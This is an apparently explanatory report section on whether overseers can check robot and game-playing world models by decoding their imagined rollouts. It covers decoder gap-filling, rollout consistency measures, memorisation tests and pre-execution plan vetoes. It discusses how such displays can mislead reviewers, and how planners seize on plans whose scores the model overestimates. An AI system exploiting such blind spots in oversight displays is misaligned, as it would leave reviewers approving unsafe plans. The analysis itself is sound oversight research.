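Suppose an overseer wants to know whether the robot's finished decoder-free model keeps track of the laptop. The overseer can test this by training a post-hoc decoder on the model's latent states. If the decoder can distinguish images that differ only in the laptop's position, the latent states must contain that information. Training a new version of the model with a joint decoder wouldn't answer the question, because reconstruction could make the new version record the laptop even if the original doesn't.

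The objection to joint decoders no longer applies if the designers deploy the version trained with the decoder, because the reviewer then sees the predictions of the model that acts. Joint decoders therefore suit overseers who can influence training, while post-hoc decoders are better for those who receive a finished model.

### How a decoder fills a gap

A decoder always produces a complete image, even if part of the scene is missing from the latent state. Many decoders learn by minimising squared error, in which case the ideal output is the average of all the training images that share a latent state:

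$$d^*(z)=\mathbb{E}[\,o\mid z\,]$$

Suppose the latent state records the robot's position and nothing about the laptop. On a brightness scale from 0 to 1, the laptop's pixels are 0.1 and the bare desk is 0.9. If the laptop was on the desk in 95% of the training images, the decoder sets those pixels to 0.95 × 0.1 + 0.05 × 0.9 = 0.14. The reviewer then sees a solid laptop on the desk in every image, even after it has fallen. If the laptop was there in only 60% of the training images, the pixels are 0.42, and the reviewer sees a faint laptop that might raise suspicion. Accidents are usually rare in training data, so the solid, misleading laptop is more likely.

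The choice of loss also affects what the decoded image shows. *Hierarchical Planning with Latent World Models* (2026) describes a decoder trained on top of the frozen V-JEPA 2 encoder, using a large set of robot-arm recordings, to minimise the absolute error. The ideal output for each pixel is then the median instead of the average. The laptop would look solid in both of the cases above, because the median is 0.1 whenever the laptop is there more than half the time.

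Joint decoders fill gaps in the same way, though they tend to have fewer gaps to fill.

### MuZero with a joint decoder

In *Demystifying MuZero Planning*, Hung Guei and colleagues trained MuZero jointly with a decoder on two board games and the Atari games Breakout, Ms. Pacman and Pong. The board games were Go, on a small 9 by 9 board, and Gomoku, in which players try to get five stones in a row on a 15 by 15 board.

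They added two terms to MuZero's usual loss:

$$\mathcal{L}=\mathcal{L}_{\text{MuZero}}+\lambda_d\sum_{k=0}^{5}\ell^d\big(o_{t+k},\,d(\hat s_{t+k})\big)+\lambda_c\sum_{k=1}^{5}\ell^c\big(s_{t+k},\,\hat s_{t+k}\big)$$

Here $\hat s_{t+k}$ is the latent state the model predicts $k$ steps ahead, and $s_{t+k}$ is the one the encoder computes from the real observation at that time. (At $k=0$ they are the same.) The first new term compares the decoder's picture with the real observation. The second, called state consistency, is a form of latent self-prediction. The coefficients $\lambda_d$ and $\lambda_c$ weight the two terms.

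The decoder term covers five imagined steps, so the dynamics network also has to preserve the information the decoder uses. The original MuZero could discard information about the laptop without increasing its loss, but in a version trained with the decoder term, doing so would usually increase the pixel error.

For each game, Guei and colleagues also trained a baseline with the same settings but no decoder term. They used state consistency in neither version for the board games. They used it in both versions for the Atari games, so the Atari baseline differs slightly from the original MuZero.

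| Game | Measure | With decoder | Without decoder |
|---|---|---|---|
| Go, 9 by 9 | Elo | 1,089 | 1,000 |
| Gomoku | Elo | 1,049 | 1,000 |
| Breakout | Average score | 359 | 383 |
| Ms. Pacman | Average score | 4,529 | 3,733 |
| Pong | Average score | 19.7 | 20.1 |

The board-game ratings come from 200 games against the baseline, which has 1,000 Elo by definition. A rating of 1,089 means scoring 62.5% in those games, and 1,049 means scoring 57%. Two equally strong players would usually each score between 43% and 57% over 200 games, so the Go network with the decoder was probably stronger than the baseline.

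This doesn't show that the decoder made it stronger, since the table compares one trained model of each kind per game, and two runs of the same method can differ considerably. Another experiment in the study suggests how large such differences are. Guei and colleagues trained eight Go models with decoders, using four decoder weights, each with and without state consistency. The ratings ranged from 919 to 1,131 with no clear trend, and four were above the baseline and four below.

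The results therefore rule out a collapse in playing strength, but not a modest gain or loss. Guei and colleagues conclude that the decoder has no significant effect overall, which agrees with earlier work on MuZero's planning by Jessica Hamrick and others. The models Guei's team trained were also much smaller than DeepMind's and ran only 16 or 18 simulations per move during training. A larger model might have more room for the additional information, but we can't tell from these five games. The *Demystifying MuZero Planning* project page offers the trained models for download.

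### What the decoded states showed

Guei and colleagues first decoded states that came straight from the encoder, before any prediction. For positions from late in training, the decoder put the stones in the right places in both board games. In the Atari games, most outlines matched, but the ghosts in Ms. Pacman were blurry and the ball in Breakout was missing.

The ball is missing from the decoded images of Breakout, a game about hitting a ball with a paddle. The agent averaged 359 points, which it could hardly have done if its latent states held no information about the ball. More likely, the ball covers so few pixels that leaving it out barely increased the decoder's error. So when an object is missing from a decoded image, the reviewer can't conclude that the model has ignored it.

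The pictures were worse for unfamiliar situations. Guei and colleagues took positions from the start of training, when the agent still played badly, and passed them to the final model, which rarely meets such positions in its own games. The pictures showed blurry stones where the boards had none, and bricks, ghosts and balls were blurred or missing. An accident is unfamiliar in much the same way, so a reviewer investigating one would get the worst pictures.

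Next they let the dynamics network predict ahead, using the actions the agent actually took, and decoded the results after 1, 5, 10 and 20 steps. The boards stayed clear over short rollouts and were blurry by 20 steps. The Atari pictures deteriorated faster, especially small and moving objects. The paddle, ghosts, ball and score digits all tended to blur.

When the model predicted an entire board game from the opening position, the decoded positions followed the course of the real game despite individual mistakes. In Atari, predictions stayed close to the real game only when made from five steps earlier. The model also predicts five steps ahead during training, which may explain the limit.

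In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, the errors stopped growing after about 100 steps. This is only slightly reassuring, because errors also level off when predictions have nothing to do with the real screen. A reviewer could probably use the predictions in these games for only a handful of steps.

### How much weight the decoder needs

In Go, the decoder worked with every weight that Guei and colleagues tried, but below a weight of 1 it sometimes misplaced stones in a ko, where the rules forbid a player from immediately recapturing a stone. Such a small error can change which moves are legal. The researchers chose a weight of 1.

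Breakout needed a much larger weight. The pictures were mostly wrong at weights of 15 or below and substantially better at 25 or above. State consistency also made them markedly clearer. Very large weights sometimes caused sudden jumps in the decoder's loss that damaged both the pictures and the agent's play, so Guei and colleagues chose 25 and limited the size of the decoder's updates.

With state consistency switched on, the Breakout agents scored 384 and 382 at the two lower weights and 359 at the two higher ones. The baseline scored 383. The drop at the higher weights might mean that clear pictures lowered the agent's score, or it might be chance, since there was again one model for each setting.

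The weight also affects how much a joint decoder can show about an ordinary MuZero. Training stays closest to the original when the weight is low, but the pictures are poor. Raising the weight improves the pictures, but also pushes the model harder to encode what the decoder needs to draw them. Fitting a post-hoc decoder to the frozen baselines would have helped to separate these two effects, but the study doesn't include one.

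### A search tree with pictures

In the log of MuZero's search described earlier, only the latent states were unreadable. Guei and colleagues decoded them for a Gomoku position. At each node of the search tree, their diagram shows both the board that the listed moves would produce under the rules and the board the decoder produces from the latent state. It also shows the network's policy and value, with values given from Black's point of view.

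At the root and at nodes A, B, D and E, the moves are legal and the two boards agree. A Gomoku player could follow these lines of play as easily as on a real board.

At node C, the search has placed a stone on an occupied point. MuZero can do this because it checks the rules only at the root. The decoder's picture is understandably blurry, since the model was never trained on the result of such a move and no correct picture exists.

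At node F, Black has already won, but the search has continued and White has completed a row of five as well. Nodes G, H and I also lie beyond the end of the game. The pictures at all four are blurry, yet the values remain sensible. White's late row of five doesn't change the value at F. The values at G, H and I are all higher than at E, so they still strongly indicate a win for Black.

To find out whether this was typical, Guei and colleagues took 500 games from late in training. They ran the model's predictions to 100 steps past the end of each game and compared its value estimates with the real result. The estimates stayed accurate until about 10 steps past the end and then got worse.

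Such nodes are a normal part of the search. They make up a larger share of the tree near the end of the game and when there are more simulations, because the search runs out of legal moves to explore.

A blurry picture in this tree was a useful warning that the search had broken the rules of the game, although legal positions also blur after 20 steps. Blur was a poor guide to whether the values were correct. The evaluations at F, G, H and I were correct despite the blurry pictures, so a reviewer who rejected every plan with blurry pictures would have thrown them out, and one who accepted them would have had to do so without a readable board.

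### How search averages out value errors

The decoded states get worse with depth, and so do the values the network computes from them. Guei and colleagues argue that MuZero still plays well because its search rarely relies on one value. As in the earlier example of the robot, the search averages the values of all the states below a branch.

Suppose the true value of a branch is 0.6, and four imagined states along it have predicted values of 0.9, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.4. The predictions are off by 0.2 on average, but their mean is exactly 0.6. If all four predictions were instead too high, at 0.8, 0.9, 0.8 and 0.7, their mean would be 0.8, also off by 0.2, so averaging would not help.

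Both patterns appeared in the experiments. Guei and colleagues averaged the values along a rollout over 1, 15 or 30 steps and compared each average with the same average computed from encoded states, which they used in place of the correct values. In Go, averaging over 15 or more steps made the error much smaller, probably because the individual values were too high at some steps and too low at others. In Gomoku, the error levelled off at around 0.2. In Pong, the number of steps averaged made no difference, which suggests a steady error in one direction, though the error stayed bounded.

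They also give a theoretical argument. Suppose the search has tried action $i$ a total of $n_i$ times. Its average estimate is

$$\bar X_i=\mu_i+\frac{1}{n_i}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i}\delta_{i,t}$$

where $\mu_i$ is the action's true value and $\delta_{i,t}$ is the error of one prediction. An established result for a standard version of tree search guarantees that it will find the best action if it runs for long enough. This still holds if the average error shrinks to zero, even when the individual errors grow with depth. The argument assumes that the errors cancel, and the evidence for this is the measurements above, so it explains the result in Go better than the one in Pong.

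More search simulations kept improving play in Go and Gomoku but made no difference in Pong, where the agent was already close to the maximum score. In Breakout and Ms. Pacman, performance fell once the search ran thousands of simulations, possibly because errors had accumulated.

Averaging improves the planner's score but not the decoded pictures an overseer sees. The planner combines hundreds of values, most of them slightly wrong, into a good decision. The overseer looks at one predicted state at a time and can't average them, because an average of many different imagined boards would not be a board. Good play is therefore weak evidence that any particular picture in the plan is right.

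Averaging also can't correct an error that all the imagined states share. If the model never represents the laptop, every value in the tree leaves out the harm of breaking it, and running a thousand simulations instead of ten won't correct the answer.

### Decoders on frozen LeWorldModel states

LeWorldModel is a harder test for a decoder than MuZero, because the decoder must produce an image of 150,528 numbers from a latent state of only 192. Maes and colleagues trained their decoder as a diagnostic tool, and its errors never affected the world model. The decoder divides the image into 196 square patches and uses a learned query for each patch to extract the relevant information from the latent state.

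The decoder could redraw the whole scene from a single latent state. Maes and colleagues then gave the model three real images and a sequence of actions, had it predict the rest without further images, and decoded its predictions. In Push-T, the decoded pictures closely followed the agent and the block. In the task where a robot arm moves a cube, they kept the scene's layout and the cube's movement but lost the gripper's angle, especially further into the future.

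In this case there is good evidence that the problem was in the latent state. A probe estimated the gripper's position from LeWorldModel's latent states almost perfectly (a correlation of 0.998) but estimated its angle poorly (0.213). The same kind of probe reached 0.917 for the angle with DINO-WM's much larger latent states, so the camera images contained the angle and LeWorldModel's encoder mostly dropped it. A reviewer could not use these pictures to check whether the gripper might catch a glass as it turns.

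Errors in a decoded image can also come from the decoder itself. In *Latent Goal Prediction from Language for Model-Based Planning*, Barbeau, Roy and colleagues (2026) trained their own LeWorldModel in three environments, froze it and fitted a decoder. They show the decoder's reconstructions of one held-out image at several points in its training, and these become steadily more accurate. The latent states were frozen throughout, so the errors in the early reconstructions came from the decoder. A blurry reconstruction may therefore mean only that the decoder needs more training.

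Barbeau and colleagues' results also show that a good drawing of the present can reveal little about how well a model plans. In the task of moving between two rooms, their decoder could draw the room, but their LeWorldModel reached the goal in 20% of attempts at the shortest distance and in none at the four longer ones. They had deliberately made planning harder than in the original experiments by using more distant goals and shorter steps.

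### When the missing object moves by itself

In *Diffusion-Steering-Based MPC with a JEPA World Action Model*, Hegde, Popov and colleagues (2026) tested what happens to objects irrelevant to the task by adding a moving dot and a sliding bar to the Push-T images. Neither object responded to the agent's actions or affected the block.

A linear probe could recover nothing about the dot and the bar from the latent states of LeWorldModel or of LeWAM, a related decoder-free model from Hegde and colleagues that also learns to choose actions. A decoder fitted to such latent states would probably have to fill in the dot and the bar from its training images, as in the laptop example. Because the dot could be almost anywhere along its path, the average of the matching training images would contain only a faint smear of it.

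Ignoring the dot helps the agent in Push-T, and Hegde and colleagues present this as an advantage. Whether it also helps an overseer depends on what the dot stands for. A person walking through the robot's room also moves in ways that can't be predicted from the robot's actions. If the model ignored that person too, the decoded plan could show an empty floor, and a reviewer could approve a plan that leads to a collision.

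A joint decoder doesn't always prevent this either. Hegde and colleagues also trained a version of Dreamer by reconstruction. In one robot-arm task, they added two wobbling boxes larger than anything the arm had to handle, and the linear probe explained 81% of the variation in the boxes' position. In another task with the same kind of boxes, it explained 1%. A more flexible probe might have recovered more, but the difference shows that nobody can assume a reconstructed object is easy to recover from the latent state.

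Overseers can run a simple test on a decoder before relying on it. They encode and decode pairs of real images that differ only in the detail they care about, such as the laptop on the desk and the laptop on the floor. If the two decoded images look the same, either the encoder has left out the laptop or the decoder fails to draw it, and the decoder can't be used to check for that accident. The test needs examples of the accident, which the designers may have to stage, and it covers only the details that somebody thought of.

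### Decoding a range of futures

A post-hoc decoder can also go wrong because it was trained on different situations from those the agent encounters. *Valdi* (2026) describes a world model that can imagine several futures from the same starting point. To avoid this mismatch, its designers trained a separate decoder for each finished model on observations collected by running that model. They argue that the decoded futures therefore faithfully reflect the model's predictions.

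This removes one source of error, but the claim is too strong. The decoder trained on latent states that the encoder computed from real images, whereas a rollout contains latent states that the dynamics model predicted. If the two differ, the decoder has to produce images from latent states unlike those it trained on.

*Valdi*'s way of choosing what to display would still be useful for rollout review. *Valdi* generated 100 futures from one starting state, decoded the last state of each, and picked the four whose final images looked least alike. Seeing four different outcomes makes a reviewer less likely to mistake one possible future for the only one. The four images don't show how probable each outcome is, so the reviewer would also want to know how many of the 100 futures ended like each of them. And if the laptop falls in only one of the 100, the selection might miss it, because a small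 laptop on the floor changes fewer pixels than a robot in a different part of the room.

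## Do the imagined futures match what then happens?

Encoding and decoding pairs of real images tests the encoder and decoder but doesn't run the dynamics model. Suppose the robot's decoder passes this test and always draws the laptop where it is. The robot then plans to drive through the charging cable, and the dynamics model wrongly predicts that the cable will slip under the wheels. The predicted latent state still has the laptop on the desk, so the decoder draws it there and the reviewer approves the plan. A sharper decoder would only make the wrong forecast more convincing. The value of a display therefore depends on how long the rollout matches what actually happens.

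### Comparing a rollout with the real outcome

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider define a faithful world model by two conditions. Let $r(s)$ be the latent state that the encoder produces when the environment is in state $s$. Let $F$ be what the environment really does, and $f$ the learned dynamics. The first condition is

$$f(r(s),a)=r(F(s,a))\quad\text{for every state }s\text{ and action }a$$

The first condition requires every one-step rollout to be faithful. Its left side is the predicted latent state, and its right side is the latent state the encoder produces after the real action. The second condition is that no two states of the environment share a latent state. Without it, an encoder that ignores the laptop would count as faithful, and so would a collapsed encoder, whose constant prediction always matches.

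Latent rollout consistency (LRC) measures how well a model meets the first condition. The researchers encode the start of a recorded episode, run the dynamics for $H$ steps with the recorded actions, and compare the predicted latent state $\hat z_H$ with the state $z_H$ that the encoder gives for what really happened. Over many episodes, numbered $e$,

$$\text{LRC}(H)=1-\frac{\sum_e\|z_{e,H}-\hat z_{e,H}\|^2}{\sum_e\|z_{e,H}-\bar z_H\|^2}$$

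where $\bar z_H$ is the average encoded state at step $H$. Exact predictions score 100%, predicting the average every time scores 0%, and anything worse is negative. Suppose the latent state is just the distance to the door, and three test drives end 1, 2 and 3 metres away. The squared differences from the average add up to 2. Predictions of 1, 2 and 2 metres have a squared error of 1, so the LRC is 50%.

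The numbers in the latent state that vary most have the most effect on the score. A laptop that falls in one drive out of a hundred would hardly change it, so a model with a high LRC may still fail to predict rare accidents.

For the second condition, Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider freeze the model and train probes to estimate physical quantities from encoded states. Good probe results suggest that the encoded states contain this information, but they can't prove that every state has its own latent state.

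### Perfect decoding with wrong dynamics

A control case in the same paper shows that the two measures can disagree completely. A cart has to swing a hanging pole upright and balance it. The planner uses the real simulator as its world model, and the encoder passes on the true state unchanged, so nothing is learned. At each decision, the planner tries 50 random action sequences and takes the first action of the best one. The researchers then add random noise to every imagined transition.

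The noise affects only the imagined future. The encoded present is still the true state, so it can be decoded perfectly at every noise level. As the noise grows, LRC and reward both fall. An overseer who checked only whether the latent states were decodable would find nothing wrong with even the noisiest version.

In another version, the dynamics are exact but the encoder is noisy. LRC collapses here too, because small errors in the starting state grow over a 30-step rollout, yet decoding stays good and the reward can stay high. A low LRC therefore doesn't show that the dynamics are inaccurate, but the picture a reviewer sees at step 30 is wrong whether the error comes from the dynamics or the encoder.

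### Three agents and three simple tasks

Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider then tested learned models. They trained DreamerV3, TD-MPC2 and LeWorldModel on Pendulum (swinging a pole upright), CartPole (the same with the pole on a moving cart) and Reacher (touching a small target with a two-part arm). Three to six numbers describe the whole state in each task. The researchers chose simple tasks because a model that can't predict one pole is unlikely to do better in a complex scene.

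The researchers trained two versions of each agent, one receiving camera images and the other the true positions and velocities, with four training runs per version. They tested the agents on 1,000 episodes per task, each with 100 steps of random actions. Because DreamerV3 samples its predictions randomly, they averaged 500 of its rollouts for each episode.

DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2, the two agents trained on reward, could solve the tasks from images even though their rollouts were inaccurate just a few steps ahead. The table gives the LRC after 10 steps in CartPole.

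| Agent | Trained on the true state | Trained on images | Trained on images and true velocities |
|---|---|---|---|
| DreamerV3 | 95.2% | 63.8% | 37.9% |
| TD-MPC2 | 97.4% | 29.6% | 80.8% |
| LeWorldModel | 100.0% | 96.7% | 99.6% |

Consistency was a poor guide to performance. From images, LeWorldModel had by far the most consistent rollouts, but it earned only 151 points, while the version trained on the true state earned 757. A version of TD-MPC2 that received one image and the true velocities had inconsistent rollouts, with an LRC of only 5% after 30 steps, but it earned 865 points, almost as many as the 878 earned by the version trained on the true state.

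Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider suggest that the reward-trained agents' policy and value networks may make up for errors in the dynamics. LeWorldModel has no such networks and depends entirely on its rollouts. Swinging the pole up takes longer than 30 steps, so accuracy over 10 steps was not enough.

They also converted the CartPole rollouts into pole angles. For all three agents, the predictions from images diverged from the real motion within 30 steps, which the paper gives as 0.6 seconds of simulated time in one place and 0.3 seconds in another. At longer horizons, the LRC of the image-based models approached that of a forecast in which nothing moves.

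Velocity was a large part of the problem. The probes' position errors were mostly between 0 and 7% of those of a control probe trained on shuffled data, but their velocity errors were between 3 and 22%. Supplying the true velocities at the start of the rollout, so that the model did not have to infer them from several images, helped TD-MPC2 a great deal but did not help DreamerV3. This kind of error is hard to spot in a decoded picture, because the first frame shows the pole in the right place even when the model has the wrong velocity.

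LeWorldModel sometimes failed even when velocities weren't missing. The researchers gave it the full CartPole state, scrambled with a reversible function that preserved all the information. It solved the task with one layer of scrambling but failed with two or three.

DreamerV3's failure matters most for the question of displays because it shows that training with a decoder throughout doesn't ensure a faithful rollout. This is because the decoder learns to reconstruct the current image from a latent state that the encoder has just updated with that image. That encourages the state to contain the current scene, but it doesn't test whether an image decoded from a state imagined ten steps ahead is accurate. The decoder in the MuZero experiments described earlier did train on imagined states, but only up to five steps ahead.

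The table still doesn't show whether decoders help or hurt, because the agents differ in many other ways and LRC measures each one in its own latent space. DreamerV3 has more to predict than LeWorldModel, since its state has 1,536 numbers rather than 192 and has to include whatever the decoder needs.

The test data may also have favoured LeWorldModel. Half of its training episodes came from the same kind of random policy as the test episodes. DreamerV3 and TD-MPC2 learned from their own attempts at the task, so some of their errors may come from being tested on actions they rarely take. Gonzalez Laiz and Schneider present their results as counterexamples to the assumption that good control implies an accurate model, and don't claim that every latent world model fails like this.

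### MuZero's errors on unfamiliar actions

He and colleagues measured how much a model's accuracy depends on the actions. They trained 30 MuZero agents on Cart Pole (here the pole only has to stay balanced), 30 on Lunar Lander (landing a small spacecraft) and 20 on the Atari game Breakout. For a given sequence of $h$ actions, they compared the rewards that the model predicted with the real ones:

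$$\left|\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k r_{t+k}-\sum_{k=0}^{h-1}\gamma^k u_{t+k}\right|$$

Here $r$ is the real reward and $u$ is the predicted one. This test is lenient because it ignores the latent states and covers only what MuZero was trained to predict.

When the agents followed their usual policy, the error was close to zero over short horizons but grew steadily up to the longest horizon tested. That was 10 steps in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander and 5 in Breakout, the same lengths used in training. From these results, He and colleagues conclude that MuZero's models are not fully value equivalent even for the policy that collected their training data.

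Then they tried every possible sequence of 8 actions in Cart Pole and of 4 actions in the other two environments, and ranked the sequences by how likely the agent was to choose them. Less likely sequences had larger errors in all three environments. This pattern seemed to become clearer with more training, possibly because a well-trained agent varies its behaviour less.

Models from early in training were also bad at evaluating the better policies that the same agent learned later, at least in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander. If a model's predictions don't show that an unfamiliar policy is good, searching deeper in the model won't either.

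To test the models on their own, He and colleagues replaced the search's learned policy prior with a uniform one and its value network with random rollouts inside the model. Without the policy prior, the search failed completely in Lunar Lander and Breakout. It worked to some extent in Cart Pole, but far less well than the same search with the real simulator. When they restored the policy prior, planning did better than the policy network alone in Cart Pole and Lunar Lander, but the gain was small compared with the gain from planning with the simulator. In Breakout, planning brought no improvement.

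Jinke He and colleagues suspect that the model helps MuZero mainly by letting it represent policies and values well, and less by finding new plans. They caution that the results may not apply to agents trained with additional losses, such as a self-prediction loss. The three environments they tested were also deterministic.

This means the forecast a reviewer sees for the agent's preferred plan is probably more accurate than the forecasts for the alternatives. Suppose the reviewer dislikes the direct route and checks the forecast for a detour around the desk. If the robot has almost never driven there, its model has had little chance to learn what happens. The reviewer could reject a safe detour because the model predicts a collision that wouldn't happen.

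### Why a planner finds the model's mistakes

Keeping close to familiar actions also protects MuZero from choosing plans because of errors in its model. A planner looks for the action sequence with the best predicted score, and a score can be high because the plan is good or because the prediction is wrong. *Latent Energy Action Planning with World Models* (2026) describes this risk for agents that plan only in latent space. The search keeps concentrating on sequences whose scores the model overestimates, and can move away from anything in the training data.

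Suppose the direct route really earns 6 points, and the planner also considers 300 strange routes that earn between 0 and 3. The model's predictions for the strange routes are wrong by up to 5 points in either direction. A few of those routes will probably appear to earn more than 6, and the planner will choose one of them. Even if most of the 301 predictions are reasonable, the reviewer sees the one that was chosen because it was much too high.

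Results from *VPFlow*, the method for learning to reach goals from recorded data, fit this account. On average over 30 datasets, its policy reached the goal 28.0% of the time without planning. Adding a search over all possible actions lowered the success rate to 10.0%. The researchers attribute this drop to unfamiliar actions that the planner scored too highly. When the same search was limited to actions the policy might produce, the success rate rose to 40.2%, and *VPFlow*'s own search method reached 52.1%.

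An LRC measured on recorded actions may therefore overstate the accuracy of the rollout behind the chosen plan. An overseer would learn more by recording the plans the agent chooses, letting it carry them out somewhere safe, and comparing the predictions with the outcomes.

### Right predictions in a different code

A predicted latent state can also differ from the encoded one and still be useful. *Visualizing MuZero Models* (de Vries, Voskuil and colleagues, 2021), an early study of MuZero's latent states, used MountainCar, a task in which a weak car has to rock back and forth to get out of a valley. The latent state had only four numbers, so a three-dimensional plot could show most of it.

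They plotted two latent paths for the same successful drive. The first used the encoder to compute a latent state from each real observation. The second started from the same latent state but used the dynamics model to predict all the later ones. The paths separated, which MuZero's loss allows, and seemed to occupy different regions of the latent space. This happened repeatedly across training runs.

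These rollouts would do badly by the LRC standard. But de Vries and colleagues tested their agents by showing them observations only at intervals, so the agents had to rely on the dynamics in between. All the agents still solved MountainCar with one observation every 10 steps, although they had trained on rollouts of only 3. One agent still solved it with gaps of up to 200 steps. The test used a single run of each version, but it suggests that the predicted states held the information the agents needed.

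One explanation is that MuZero represents the same facts differently in encoded and predicted states. Its policy and value networks train on both kinds, so they can learn to use both. A post-hoc decoder trained only on encoded states, like *Valdi*'s, could then turn a correct prediction into a false picture. Designers who want to display rollouts should therefore train the decoder on predicted states too.

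De Vries and colleagues tested two ways of bringing the paths together. One added a self-prediction loss with a stop-gradient, and the other added a decoder that had to reproduce the real observations from predicted states. Both brought the paths closer, but self-prediction was more effective. Both also sped up learning in MountainCar, where rewards are rare, without changing the final performance. Neither consistently helped in Cart Pole.

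The agent that went 200 steps without observations was trained with self-prediction. So on this simple task, the loss that best aligned the rollouts also produced the model that could go longest without observations.

### Prediction or memory?

A model could produce realistic rollouts by recalling similar episodes from training, without learning why things move as they do, and might then fail as soon as something unusual happened. Francisco, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Recovered or Memorized?*, tested whether TD-MPC2 does this on a pendulum. They trained 35 models, five in each of seven settings that varied the rollout length, the size of the latent state and the noise added to the data.

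The researchers translated each rollout into observations with a linear formula, then scored how closely the predicted path matched the real one. A score of 1 means a perfect match, and 0 means the error was as large as it would be if the model had predicted no movement. For comparison, they built a memoriser, which finds the most similar stored observation and repeats what it retrieves.

| | 5 steps | 10 steps | 25 steps |
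|---|---|---|---|
| TD-MPC2, standard setting | 0.60 | 0.58 | −0.01 |
| Best simple alternative | 0.47 (memoriser) | 0.28 (memoriser) | 0 (no movement) |
| Settings in which TD-MPC2 was significantly better | 2 of 7 | 6 of 7 | 0 of 7 |
| Relative error after an intervention, standard setting | 1.00 | 1.61 | 2.09 |

At 10 steps, TD-MPC2 clearly did more than recall stored observations. At 5 steps the memoriser was harder to beat, perhaps because a pendulum doesn't move far in that time. At 25 steps, no setting was significantly better than predicting that the pendulum would stay where it was.

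The last row comes from a different test. Francisco and colleagues changed part of the latent state, as if someone had moved the pendulum, and had the model predict what would follow. They made the matching change in the simulator and compared the two responses. A model that predicted no response at all would have a relative error of 1. At 10 and 25 steps, the average error was above 1 in every setting, so predicting no response would have been more accurate on average.

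These interventions resemble what a reviewer does when exploring what might go wrong, such as asking what the robot would do if the cable lay 20 centimetres further to the left. A model whose rollout follows the real path for 10 steps could still be wrong about the changed scene.

These results have limitations. The linear formula would miss anything that TD-MPC2 represents in a more complicated way, and the interventions changed only one selected part of the latent state. The tests also used unusual states, in which the pendulum moved faster than random actions could make it. The path measure, by contrast, could make the match look closer than it was, because it compares the shapes of two paths and allows one to run ahead of the other. Timing can matter to a reviewer, since a robot that enters a corridor one second late might meet somebody there.

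Francisco and colleagues suggest that the lack of a decoder may explain TD-MPC2's weaknesses, but they didn't test a model that has one. DreamerV3 has a decoder, yet its rollouts on similar tasks are inaccurate, which makes this explanation less convincing.

### Larger tasks, and why success is a poor guide

All tests of faithfulness so far have used small environments: poles, a two-part arm, a car in a valley, a lander and one Atari game. None included a cluttered room or a person walking through one. Larger experiments mostly measure whether a plan works, which is easier but doesn't show whether the predicted states were right.

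*VPFlow*'s models, for example, planned well even though their imagined states were very far from the encodings of what actually happened. They learn only to predict how close each imagined state is to the goal. When the researchers trained them to predict the next latent state instead, prediction error fell by one to eight orders of magnitude, but success did not improve on any of the four datasets they examined. It dropped from 78.4% to 28.0% in one set of manipulation tasks, and from 79.2% to zero in another because the encoder collapsed. This comparison isn't a fair test of next-state prediction, since the researchers added nothing to prevent collapse, and shrinking the latent states automatically reduces the error.

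Planning can also fail when the predictions are accurate. Alrasheed, Azam and Akhtar (2026), in *The Planning Limits of Latent World Models*, trained predictors on top of frozen image and video encoders, including V-JEPA 2, and tested them on 16 robot-arm tasks from Meta-World. With rollouts of 5 steps, their best model succeeded 40% of the time when the target was 20 steps away. When they replaced the model with the real simulator, which makes no errors, success was still only 41%. With a target 5 steps away, planning with the simulator succeeded 92% of the time. The planner failed on the farther targets because it judged each plan by how close it came to the target, and useful moves, such as reaching around an object to grasp it, can first increase the distance.

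*The Objective Is the Bottleneck* (2026) reports a similar case with LeWorldModel on a two-room navigation task. Planning reached 94% of goals that were 25 steps away but only 26% of those 100 steps away. Of three saved versions of the model, the one with the least accurate one-step predictions was the best at reaching distant goals. *Hidden Failure Modes in Latent World-Model Planning from Offline Data*, by Vesessook and Yang, also finds that planning can fail even when the learned representation is usable. An overseer therefore can't use a robot's success or failure to judge whether its rollouts are good.

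Alrasheed and colleagues ran one test of the predictions themselves. They gave the model the actions the robot had really taken, along with 15 random sequences, and checked which prediction came closest to the real future. When the model predicted all the way to the moment being compared, the test identified the real actions more reliably as that moment moved further away, up to 20 steps. This is encouraging because it means errors did not overwhelm the prediction. But the test only requires the prediction from the real actions to be closer than the 15 others. A prediction could pass by putting the arm in roughly the right place, even if it leaves standing a glass that the arm really knocked over.

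The evidence from real robots is weaker. On 2,958 recorded episodes from BridgeData V2, a collection of robot-arm data, the predictors ranked the recorded actions above random ones only for targets up to 5 steps ahead, and some did not do so reliably at any distance. V-JEPA 2-AC favoured the recorded actions for a target one step ahead but was close to chance at ten. Scoring plans by distance may again explain some of these weak results. No robot acted on the predictions in these tests.

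The same study measured how much performance drops when a planner relies on a rollout without checking it. When the planner received only the first image and then worked from its own predictions, it completed 36% of the Meta-World episodes with 30-step rollouts. It completed 52% when it received a new observation after every step. A robot that had to stick to a plan approved in advance would face a similar handicap.

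## Which oversight tasks become harder without a viewable rollout?

Removing the decoder harms some oversight tasks more than others. Someone approving a plan needs the forecast before the robot moves, while an accident investigator can spend weeks studying it. Even a rollout that stays accurate for only a few steps can help a reviewer, depending on the task.

### Vetoing a plan before it runs

With predicted images, a reviewer can see the laptop fall, then stop the robot before it sets off. Robotics researchers have already built this step, usually with software as the reviewer. *Reimagination with Test-time Observation Interventions* (2025) describes a robot arm in a toy kitchen that gets its candidate plans from a trained policy. A world model predicts each plan's outcome, and an AI model that can interpret images rejects any plan that looks unsafe, such as one where the arm would hit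 an object unrelated to the task. If no plan is acceptable, the system can ask a person to step in. *World Model for Robot Learning* (2026), a survey, describes similar systems in which software scores the imagined consequences and picks an action.

A forecast has to extend far enough to include the dangerous moment. The robot-arm tasks that Alrasheed and colleagues used take 16 to 53 steps, but with five-step rollouts their model ranked actions reliably only five to ten steps ahead. A reviewer could judge the next reach or turn, but would have to review the robot's plans several more times before the task was finished. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) warns that approving each decision degrades into rubber-stamping when there are many.

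A reviewer who sees only predicted rewards and values can veto a plan that has a low score or a large predicted penalty. But the planner has already compared the scores and chosen the best plan, so a person who reads the same numbers adds little. The numbers may also sway the reviewer. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* describes an experiment by Green and Chen (2019), who gave people a pretrial case file with or without an algorithm's risk score. The score didn't make their decisions more accurate, and the participants anchored on it. Judging defendants is very different from judging robot plans, so the experiment is only weak evidence of how predicted values might affect a reviewer.

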